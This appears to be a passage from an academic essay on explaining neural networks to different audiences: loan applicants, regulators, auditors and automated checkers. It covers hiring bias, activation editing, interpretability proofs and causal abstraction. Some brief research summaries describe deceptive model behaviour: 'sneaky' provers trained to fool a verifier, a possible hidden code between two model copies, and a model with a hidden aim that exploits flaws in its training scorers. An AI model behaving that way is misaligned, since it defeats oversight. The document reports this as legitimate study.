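Counterfactual explanations are also local, meaning that each one applies to a single case. Another applicant with the same income may need a different change, so even many such letters would not necessarily tell a compliance officer the bank's general policy. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) rate explanation methods for a bank's fraud detection system on a scale from 1 to 5. Counterfactuals get 5.00 for users but 2.76 for compliance, while general rules extracted from the model get 2.86 for users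 and 5.00 for compliance. They calculated these scores with a formula from their own judgements, not from measurements, but the difference makes sense because a customer needs to know about her own case, while a compliance officer has to document thousands.

### A cause is not yet a legal reason

All three statements about the applicant's loan identify something that made a difference to the refusal, but they don't show whether the bank was allowed to take it into account. The GDPR prohibits basing an automated decision on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, unless there are suitable safeguards and either the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Postcodes are not on the list of sensitive data, but European discrimination law can still cover a neutral factor that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation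 may defend such a factor as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The engineer can measure how much the postcode adds to the score, but that can't show whether the bank's aim is legitimate.

A fact can also be legally decisive without causing the score. Suppose the bank needed the applicant's explicit consent to automate the decision and never asked for it. The missing consent makes the refusal unlawful, but nobody could discover it by looking inside the network, which would have given her 0.23 even if she had consented.

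Traditionalists and pragmatists can disagree about whether asking for a legal reason changes what needs explaining, but either way the applicant needs a fact about the decision and a rule that makes that fact relevant. Kitcher and Salmon's worry that people can invent any relevance relation they like has less force here, because legislatures and courts, not the applicant, decide which grounds are unlawful, even if they sometimes leave the answer unclear.

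An auditor checking whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity usually needs to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants, which is sensitive data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes a provision added in July 2026 under which organisations that develop or use AI systems may process such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AI Act previously allowed this only for high-risk systems. The provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias in other systems.

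### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Findings about internals are more useful when it is unclear which factor a model responded to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models real IT CVs and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt and averaged the results over the four.

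Karvonen and Marks found that with simple prompts, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates stayed below 2 percentage points in four models whose weights anyone can download. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the difference in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models that had to answer yes or no developed differences of 6 to 9 points. The difference disappeared when these models wrote out their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

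Whenever such a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias in the commercial models was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain it.

The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who used this reasoning in rejection letters would give candidates plausible reasons but omit the one that might be unlawful.

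Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the bias from the four open-weight models by editing their activations. For race, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented texts about decisions, and average its activations separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other and adjust for how much each activation normally varies. After rescaling to length 1, this gives a direction u.
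3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the positions of the two averages along u.
4. When the model reads a CV, move its activations v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. If the two averages lie at 3 and −1, for example, b is 1. Activations at 2.5 and −0.5 would then both move to 1, so they would no longer differ along this direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender in every layer and at every position in the text.

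The differences in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three of the models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Karvonen and Marks did not edit the commercial models, so the study does not show whether the same edit would work on them.

An experiment with anonymous CVs comes closest to addressing a question that a court might ask. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The outputs alone don't show whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks had identified a direction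 for race in the models' activations using separate texts in which names signalled race. Moving activations to the midpoint of that direction greatly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

Karvonen and Marks concede that they cannot isolate race as the only explanation, since a direction that tracks race may also carry other information. An auditor would also want to know what effect editing unrelated directions has, as in the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a convincing result would only describe the model's general tendency. A candidate would still have to show that this tendency affected her own application, and a court would have to decide whether the employer had a defence.

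### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

An employer or a bank may prefer that nobody finds such a bias. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when the law requires explanations, the organisation explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation usually have opposing interests. Since different methods and settings can give different explanations of the same decision, the organisation can choose a flattering one without stating anything false.

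The bank could do this with the three counterfactuals. Suppose it measures distance by dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies between applicants. If debts typically vary by €10,000 and missed payments by one, the €7,500 change in debts has a distance of 0.75 and the change in missed payments has a distance of 1. The change in debts is smaller, so the bank tells the applicant about her debts. If the bank instead takes €5,000 as the typical variation in debts, perhaps because it looks at a narrower group of customers, the distance for debts rises to 1.5 and it tells her about her missed payments.

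The bank can also assign a large distance to any change of postcode because moving house is difficult. This would be reasonable if the applicant only wanted to know what to change before reapplying, but it would keep her from learning about the one factor she might be able to challenge in court.

Banks may also introduce errors unintentionally. Evite and colleagues note that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn attribution scores into ordinary prose for customer-facing staff, and that this prose may be plausible without being faithful to the scoring model.

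One remedy is to make the choices before a case arises. Regulators could require lenders to use one comparison group, or to report every change that would have reversed a refusal on its own. The applicant would then learn about her postcode as well as her debts and missed payments. But in some cases only a combination of changes would reverse the decision. The fraud detection system that Mestre and colleagues describe has 87 inputs, which make 3,741 possible pairs, too many to cover in a concise letter.

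Another remedy is to give a regulator or court the information that the applicant does not receive. Under the ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company that claims a trade secret must hand the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot contain a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. The court in Vienna had also asked whether the authority could use this information to check the accuracy of the company's explanation. The ruling does not specify how to test an explanation of a neural network, and a formula may be of little help in doing so.

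An authority that can submit test applications with different postcodes may not need the bank's explanation. Bordt and colleagues also think other mechanisms can often achieve the law's aims better than these explanations. But the test cases have to resemble real ones. The hiring models, for example, would have seemed nearly unbiased if tested only with simple prompts.

### Why believe that a model is safe enough?

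When a supervisor asks whether a model is safe enough, the topic of her question is that the model's risks are acceptable, and the alternative is that some serious risk remains. Anything that helps her decide between the two is relevant, including test results, incident records and findings about internals. She need not be asking what caused any of the model's outputs.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or to investigate the most serious risks. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to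 cover activations, but the Act does not require the Commission to examine them or developers to explain them.

The July 2026 changes come closer to requiring explanations, though of AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models underneath. They put the Commission's AI Office in charge of some of these systems, such as those where the same group of companies developed both the system and the model. For these systems, the Office can order a company to provide access to the system and "explanations relating to" it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

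The provision doesn't specify what these explanations must explain, so officials will have to choose the why-question themselves. If they order an explanation of a hiring system in general, the company can choose what to explain and what to contrast it with. Officials can test the answer if they ask why the system selects more candidates for interview from one college than from another when their CVs are otherwise the same.

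On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers the models that pose the most serious risks, and says that evaluators should have adequate access to them, including their activations where appropriate. This is the closest any of these texts comes to calling for evidence from internals. But it provides only for evaluators' access, and a developer can follow the Code without explaining the model's mechanisms.

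Regulators have a case for asking for evidence from a network's internals, since ordinary tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a reassuring result that changed once researchers altered its activations. But a general duty to submit such evidence could easily produce weak submissions. Joshi and colleagues found that even researchers often word their claims too strongly, and companies trying to satisfy a regulator have more reason to do so.

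A supervisor could avoid some of this by asking for a specific claim and a test that might have refuted it. If a developer claimed to have removed the influence of race from a hiring model, a diagram of the direction it edited would prove little. Karvonen and Marks supported their repair with interview rates from prompts that differed from the texts they had used to find the direction. A supervisor could accept those results even if she doubted that the direction represents only race. She would need new tests if employers started using the model to review candidates' social media histories, which Karvonen and Marks did not study.

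## What does an explanation have to be for an automated checker?

A supervisor who has decided which claim to test, and how, could have a program run the test and report whether the claim passed. The program would then be the audience for the developer's explanation. Somebody has to settle what to take as given and what to count as an answer before the program can run, whereas with a human audience the explainer has to guess both.

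Not every pragmatic theory allows an automated checker as an audience. Achinstein holds that explaining something means making it understandable to someone, and a program that compares two numbers doesn't understand anything. Van Fraassen's definition of an answer doesn't mention a listener, so a programmer can supply the topic, contrast class, relevance relation and background knowledge, and the program can use them to sort answers. Harding and colleagues' measure also applies if someone specifies how bad a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection would be.

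### Swapping whatever should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a checker for hypotheses about how a network produces a behaviour. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what fact about the input each part stores. The program then makes the swaps that the hypothesis implies are harmless. Suppose the bank's engineer claims that one component stores whether debts are high, another stores whether the postcode is flagged, and nothing else affects the network's predictions. The program would:

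1. Choose an applicant at random, for example one with high debts and an unflagged postcode.
2. Run the network on a random applicant with high debts, and copy the debt component's activation.
3. Run it on a random applicant with an unflagged postcode, and copy the postcode component's activation.
4. Take the remaining activations from an applicant chosen without any restriction.
5. Finish the calculation with this mixture, and measure the error in predicting whether the first applicant defaulted.

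After many repetitions, the score is

performance recovered = (E_shuffled − E_swapped) / (E_shuffled − E_network)

Here E_network is the average error of the unchanged network, E_swapped is the average error of the mixtures, and E_shuffled is the network's error when the correct labels are shuffled among the inputs. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic is that the network performs this well on a given set of inputs, and the alternative is that it does no better than with shuffled labels. An answer lists facts about the input and where the network stores them. The answer is good if preserving those facts is enough to preserve the performance.

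Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. One hypothesis named three attention heads that pass the answer to the output and specified what two of them depend on. It recovered 88% of the network's performance. When the team also specified what the third head depends on, the figure fell to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which gives it more chances to fail. A hypothesis that says only that the whole network matters permits no swap that could lower performance, so it scores 100%. The score therefore means little unless the reader also considers how specific the hypothesis is.

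Even the team found the scores hard to interpret. A simple account of induction heads recovered 35% of the performance, and a version that let the heads use more information recovered 86%. One of the method's creators later said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A low score could mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but omits minor factors. The results still led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later, according to the same researcher.

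The program also can't distinguish facts that always occur together in its data. Suppose the applicants with flagged postcodes in the bank's test set are exactly the ones with high debts. The engineer could then say that a component stores debts when it really stores postcodes, and the score would be the same. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses separate tests, rather than a single score, to check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts.

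Some explanations may never have a human reader. Redwood Research's team hoped that a program could search for explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one act alike, and tell from the explanations' structure alone whether the untrusted model was deceiving people. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how either one works. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect the task, so the variants should work as the original does. They then check whether the network's activations resemble those of its variants more than those of the other network.

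For the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", a result of 1 means that this comparison can't distinguish the two networks. The results averaged 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two families. An account of a small model may therefore also fit a larger one in the same family, but the comparison doesn't provide that account.

### Proving a network's accuracy on a budget

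Testing a network on sampled inputs can miss failures on other inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. All the networks worked in much the same way. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

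There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a program can try them all. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof only has to check inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and also tested their approach on 604 more networks with different input lengths. The table shows four of the strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

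| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of what each path does | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same account, without a technique for combining related terms | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the guarantee as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length as a measure of its simplicity. A shorter proof tends to give a weaker guarantee because it assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't check. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two terms, which are 5 and −3 for some inputs and −2 and 4 for the rest. The lead is always 2. A proof that takes the worst value of each term separately gives a lower bound of −2 − 3 = −5, so it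 can't guarantee that the network is right. A researcher who knows how the terms vary together can add them before taking the worst case, which gives a lower bound of 2.

A better explanation can give a tighter guarantee without lengthening the proof. Some strategies assume that the head's attention follows one simple pattern, and their guarantees were higher for networks closer to that pattern. Closeness to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee for the strategy that showed this most clearly. But when Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, and the guarantee became worthless.

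Such a proof is meant to give evidence that the network is right at least, say, 95% of the time, which doesn't require explaining why it is right. Trying every input gives the best possible guarantee without revealing anything about how the network works. An explanation becomes useful to the verifier only when there is a limit on the number of operations. A traditionalist can reply that the head's bias toward large numbers explains the networks' success however much computation is available, and that the limit affects only whether a proof has to mention that bias.

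In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a verifier is a program that reads the interpretation, as a string of symbols, together with the network's weights. It returns a number that must not exceed the network's true accuracy. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy this rule, so only a high number is informative. People may learn little from a successful proof. Gross and colleagues could confirm some details, such as that one part of the calculation hardly depends on the last number, but they report no qualitatively new insights.

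Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) considers this manual work the main bottleneck for larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes the problem easier by changing the network. It replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 with a short symbolic program, adjusts the model under constraints, and verifies the resulting circuit on 1,280 prompts. The proof does not cover the original GPT-2, so someone who asks how that model works still has no answer.

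### Rebuilding activations from a description

Other checkers accept explanations in ordinary language. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what makes individual neurons in GPT-2 activate. A model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on texts, and the description's score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, extend this idea to the whole list of activations in one layer at one position in a text. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, describes the activations in words. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild them from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for the second copy: nobody knows what an activation encodes,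 so nobody can check the description directly. The score is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

If the reconstruction error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, the score is 0.7. The two copies start with scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The question here is which activations the network had, out of all those it might have had, and this is not a why-question. A description could score well even if it left out both what caused the activations and how they affected the output. The reconstructor's background knowledge is also harder to inspect than a proof verifier's, because it is stored in a language model's weights.

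The two copies also learn together, so they could develop a private code. The score doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so there is little sign of a hidden code.

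Readable descriptions can still be false. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the passage never mentions. Such errors remained about equally common throughout training, and the writing got worse. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. yogesh objects that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues share this worry, and they advise readers to look for themes that recur at several positions and confirm them by other methods.

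In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the high-scoring descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response. They later found such examples in the training data, which gave them a likely answer to why the model responded in Russian.

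### Can training for a program make text easier for people?

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds.
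2. The prover learns two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.

People then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it solved many problems, but its solutions became harder for people to judge and eventually largely unintelligible. When they trained a helpful prover with the verifier, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and substantially more of them were correct. But it still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that the researchers call a "legibility tax".

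The size of the verifier affected the results. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and training went similarly when it had up to about a sixtieth. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder is a large part of the model being explained, so it might be worth testing whether a much smaller one would lead to clearer descriptions.

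A solution can convince a program and still be wrong. The researchers also trained provers only to raise the verifier's score, and counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to these attacks until the fourth round. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

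The experiment gives some reason to hope that text suited to a limited program will also suit a person in a hurry. But the solutions, like the explanations of LSAT answers, explain why one should believe a result. Kirchner and colleagues state that legibility, as they define it, ignores how the prover reasoned.

### Who chose the question?

The bank could use a proof verifier to show that its network predicts defaults correctly for at least 95% of possible applicants. The proof might be correct but useless to an auditor who wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions. Gross and colleagues' method works for any measure that somebody can define precisely, so the bank could instead try to prove that changing the postcode never changes a decision. The bank can't use the verifier to decide which of these claims to prove, but an auditor who reads the claim can ask for a different one.

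The choice of question also affected the evidence for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a hidden aim, much like the one Marks and colleagues' teams had audited. Agents that could read the verbaliser's descriptions sometimes found the aim without access to the training data. This result supplies part of the comparison that the earlier audit lacked. A language model graded the agents' reports. The researchers thought an existing grading rule gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause, compared the resulting grades with their own judgements of 22 reports, and then used the same rule for all the runs.

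Under this rule, a report succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in the programs that score models during training. The descriptions helped agents establish this, whether the agents had all of the training data or none of it. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, so an auditor who needed a list of the habits would have had little reason to use the descriptions.

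## Can one causal account of a network serve every audience?

Explanations of the bank's network, whether for the refused applicant or a proof verifier, are all about the same weights. Perhaps, then, there is a single complete account of the network, and each audience needs only the part that concerns it.

### One text, many readers

The "ideal explanatory text" that the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1981 would serve every audience, although nobody ever writes it out in full. As Lloyd and Anderson describe his view, actual explanations fall on a scale between this text and statements that reveal nothing about it. A statement carries more explanatory information the more it would help someone who hadn't seen the text answer questions about it. For example, "The postcode raised your score" would tell the applicant whether another postcode would have lowered her score, but not which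 component of the network was responsible.

Salmon took up the idea because it separates relevance from the audience. The text contains every relevant consideration, and a listener's interests only determine which parts are worth stating. The physician, barrister, carriage-builder and town planner in Hanson's road accident example would each cite a different part of the same text. Railton himself suggested that different sciences fill in different parts of it.

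Nobody can consult a complete causal account of most events, but neural networks look like an exception. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network.

Lloyd and Anderson reply, as in their defence of van Fraassen, that such an ideal text would make no practical difference, because people can learn its contents only through the theories they currently accept. Railton concedes that people often can't say how much explanatory information a statement carries, because they don't fully know what the ideal text looks like.

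This argument is weaker for a network. If two engineers disagree about whether another postcode would have lowered the score, they can run the network to find out. But the network's computation differs from Railton's text because it includes everything, not only what is relevant. The weights don't indicate which multiplications matter to a refusal or which neurons belong together as a part. The engineers need a theory of how networks work to decide that, so Lloyd and Anderson's point applies again.

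Lloyd and Anderson also question Railton's scale, suggesting that a terse statement may be fully explanatory in the context where someone asked for it. Railton would rank a one-sentence letter far below the full calculation, even though the applicant can use only the letter.

### Two correct summaries of one network

A defender of the single account therefore needs a way to shorten it without making it false. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, provides one. They describe a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the others. To relate a network to a simpler model, a researcher specifies an alignment in two steps:

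1. Divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the simpler model. Put any left over into a group that the simpler model ignores.
2. For each group, state how its values translate into a value of the corresponding simple variable.

The simpler model is a "constructive abstraction" of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the simpler model:

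translate(network after intervention) = simpler model after translated intervention

This has to hold for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the simpler model.

Suppose a network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called a, b and c. Three neurons each hold one of them, and an output neuron adds them up. Here are two simpler models:

| | Intermediate step | Neurons that stand for it | Output |
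|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | p = a + b | First and second | p + c |
| Model 2 | q = b + c | Second and third | a + q |

In each model, another variable stands for the remaining neuron and passes its number on.

Researchers test such models with interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Sutter and colleagues used. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. Replacing the values of the first and second neurons with their values from a source input, (4, 5, 7), changes the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Model 1 predicts this, because p becomes 9 and 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing the second and third instead gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, which Model 2 predicts because q becomes 12 and 1 + 12 = 13. Each model passes every test of this kind that it has a prediction for, so both are constructive abstractions of the same network.

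The two models are compatible. Model 1 makes no prediction about the swap that gives 13, because that swap replaces only one of the two neurons that correspond to p. The models would conflict only if someone also claimed that the network forms a + b rather than b + c, but this network stores neither sum.

The definition still rules out wrong summaries. Suppose a second network has one neuron that holds a + b and another that holds c. Model 1 fits it, but Model 2 doesn't. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give these neurons the values 3 and 3, yet b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no translation can recover it. (Sutter and colleagues' proof that almost any algorithm fits almost any network doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct.)

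The bank's audiences might also group the same facts differently. In the formula used for the legal examples, debts added 0.12 to the applicant's score, missed payments 0.06 and her postcode 0.05. An auditor may want to separate her financial record (0.18) from her postcode (0.05). The applicant may prefer to separate the debts she can still pay down (0.12) from everything she can't change before she reapplies (0.11). Both summaries follow from one formula, which is the sort of case Railton's defender has in mind.

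A simple model rarely fits a real network exactly, so researchers have to measure how close it comes. Geiger and colleagues' measure requires choosing how to calculate the distance between the predicted and actual results, how probable each intervention is, and how to combine the distances into one number. The choice of probabilities can make the same account good for one audience and bad for another. Suppose an account treats the postcode's 0.05 as a constant. It makes no error when debts change, but an error of 0.05 when a flagged postcode becomes an unflagged one. The average error is then 0.0005 for an engineer who expects one change in a hundred to involve the postcode, and 0.05 for an auditor who changes only the postcode.

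### How many accounts fit a small network?

The sum network is invented, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the accounts that fit networks they had trained. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had so few neurons that Méloux and colleagues could try every possible circuit.

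They first searched for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. In a second search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

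As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues consider most of these accounts incompatible because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. By that standard, Models 1 and 2 of the sum network are also incompatible, although both are true of it, so 45,543 is not the number of accounts that contradict each other. The circuit search also shows only what a circuit can do with the rest of the network removed. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself may contribute little when the whole network is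 running. The 159 matches are better evidence of real ambiguity because Méloux and colleagues made the swaps in the complete network.

Some of the ambiguity arises because these networks do so little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell significantly, though only up to four gates. They don't claim that the counts apply to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at that scale has to show why it would.

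Van Fraassen and Achinstein have been cited in support of a pragmatic response, which accepts several accounts of a network if each helps people predict or control it. This suits an engineer who wants to change the network's answers, because any account that correctly predicts the effect of changing certain neurons will do. It doesn't suit an auditor checking that a developer has removed a behaviour, because a circuit that the account leaves out may still be able to produce it. Van Fraassen would also want more than usefulness, because someone who answers "because this neuron computes AND" is asserting that it does.

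Simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a quite different account. They find it more promising to require that an account cover the whole network or show that whatever it omits has no causal role. But Models 1 and 2 both cover every neuron in the sum network, so more than one account can meet even this stricter requirement.

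### When do two accounts come to the same thing?

Some of these accounts may differ only in how they describe the same process. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, the two accounts of the first network, Models 1 and 2, are different interpretations, because the second network, which has one neuron for a + b, implements Model 1 but not Model 2.

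Before comparing language models, Sun and Toneva tried their test on a task where they knew the right answer. A network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this by hand. Four sort the list and then check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm and compared the networks' activations. A score of 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish two networks, and networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks that sort averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with networks that count.

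The intermediate figure is reasonable, since algorithms that all sort can still differ in how they do it, such as whether they put the numbers in ascending or descending order. As Sun and Toneva say, whether that makes them different interpretations depends on how much detail one wants. They prefer the word "interpretation" to "algorithm" because an interpretation depends on a chosen level of description, and they argue that a definition of equivalence needs such a level too. Someone who asks only whether a network sorts can treat the four as one account, but an engineer who has to repair the sorting needs to distinguish them.

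### Answers that the computation does not contain

Pluralists, who think no single account can serve every audience, have a stronger argument than the number of circuits. Even a complete description of the forward computation, the steps from input to output, leaves some questions unanswered. For example, two banks could have networks with exactly the same weights but different histories.

| Question | First bank | Second bank |
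|---|---|---|
| Why did the network come to penalise people who have just changed jobs? | Such people had defaulted more often | A clerk had wrongly recorded their loans as defaults |
| What is this component for? | It reduced the network's errors during training | Nothing, since it is left over from the random starting weights |
| Was the network allowed to use postcodes? | Yes | No, because a law forbids it |

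An engineer who has only the weights can't tell which bank they came from, so she can't find these answers in them. The second row depends on what "for" means. If a component's function is whatever it now contributes to the output, she can find it by studying the computation. But when Wang and colleagues suggested that two attention heads lower the correct name's score because this reduces training loss, they were asking why the heads are there, which is a question about the network's history.

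Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, raise the third kind of question. They argue that a description of a model is irrelevant to someone contesting a decision if it leaves out normative considerations. They are right that the description alone won't win the case for the second bank's applicant. But their claim is too strong, because she can't object to the use of her postcode until somebody establishes that the network used it.

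Railton's defender can answer that the ideal text can include more than the forward computation. A causal model that also covers the lending records and the training process contains the answers in the first two rows. The answer in the third row is harder to include. The larger model could include the passing of the law as an event, but the law had no effect on the second bank's network, and a description of causes doesn't settle whether the law covers this use of postcodes. Harding and colleagues would have the supervisor supply the rule herself and use the causal account only to find out whether the postcode was a cause. A large enough causal account could then help answer every audience's question, even though it wouldn't contain all of the answers.

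### One tested record, several answers

This suggests a middle position, in which researchers keep one body of tested evidence and draw a separate answer from it for each audience. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues develop a version based on van Fraassen's general philosophy of science. They think earlier work, such as Naik and Turán's, used van Fraassen's account of why-questions but overlooked that scientific explanations come from a theory. They therefore want to build a theory of a model before anyone asks a particular question, then use it to answer many questions.

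Van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if it fits what people observe. Müller and colleagues turn this into three requirements for a theory of a model. The theory must match every output observed so far, predict new outputs well enough for its users, and allow a program to revise it when a new observation contradicts it. If two theories meet these requirements, people may choose the one they find more useful.

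Their program, CoBoT, builds a theory out of rules. Applied to the bank, it would work roughly like this:

1. Get the network's decision on an application, and use an attribution method to pick the inputs that mattered most, say debts and missed payments.
2. Look at the existing rules for those two inputs. If one covers the application and gives the right decision, change nothing.
3. If no rule covers the application, add one for it alone. Then merge neighbouring rules that give the same decision, unless the merged rule would overlap another.
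4. If a rule covers the application but gives the wrong decision, break the rule up into its individual cases and merge again.

A finished rule might be "refuse if debts are between 28 and 35 and there are two or three missed payments". The bank could tell the applicant which rule applied to her and the nearest accepting rule, show a compliance officer all the rules, and let an auditor search for the ones that mention postcodes. Müller and colleagues offer the program as a proof of concept and discuss its usefulness qualitatively.

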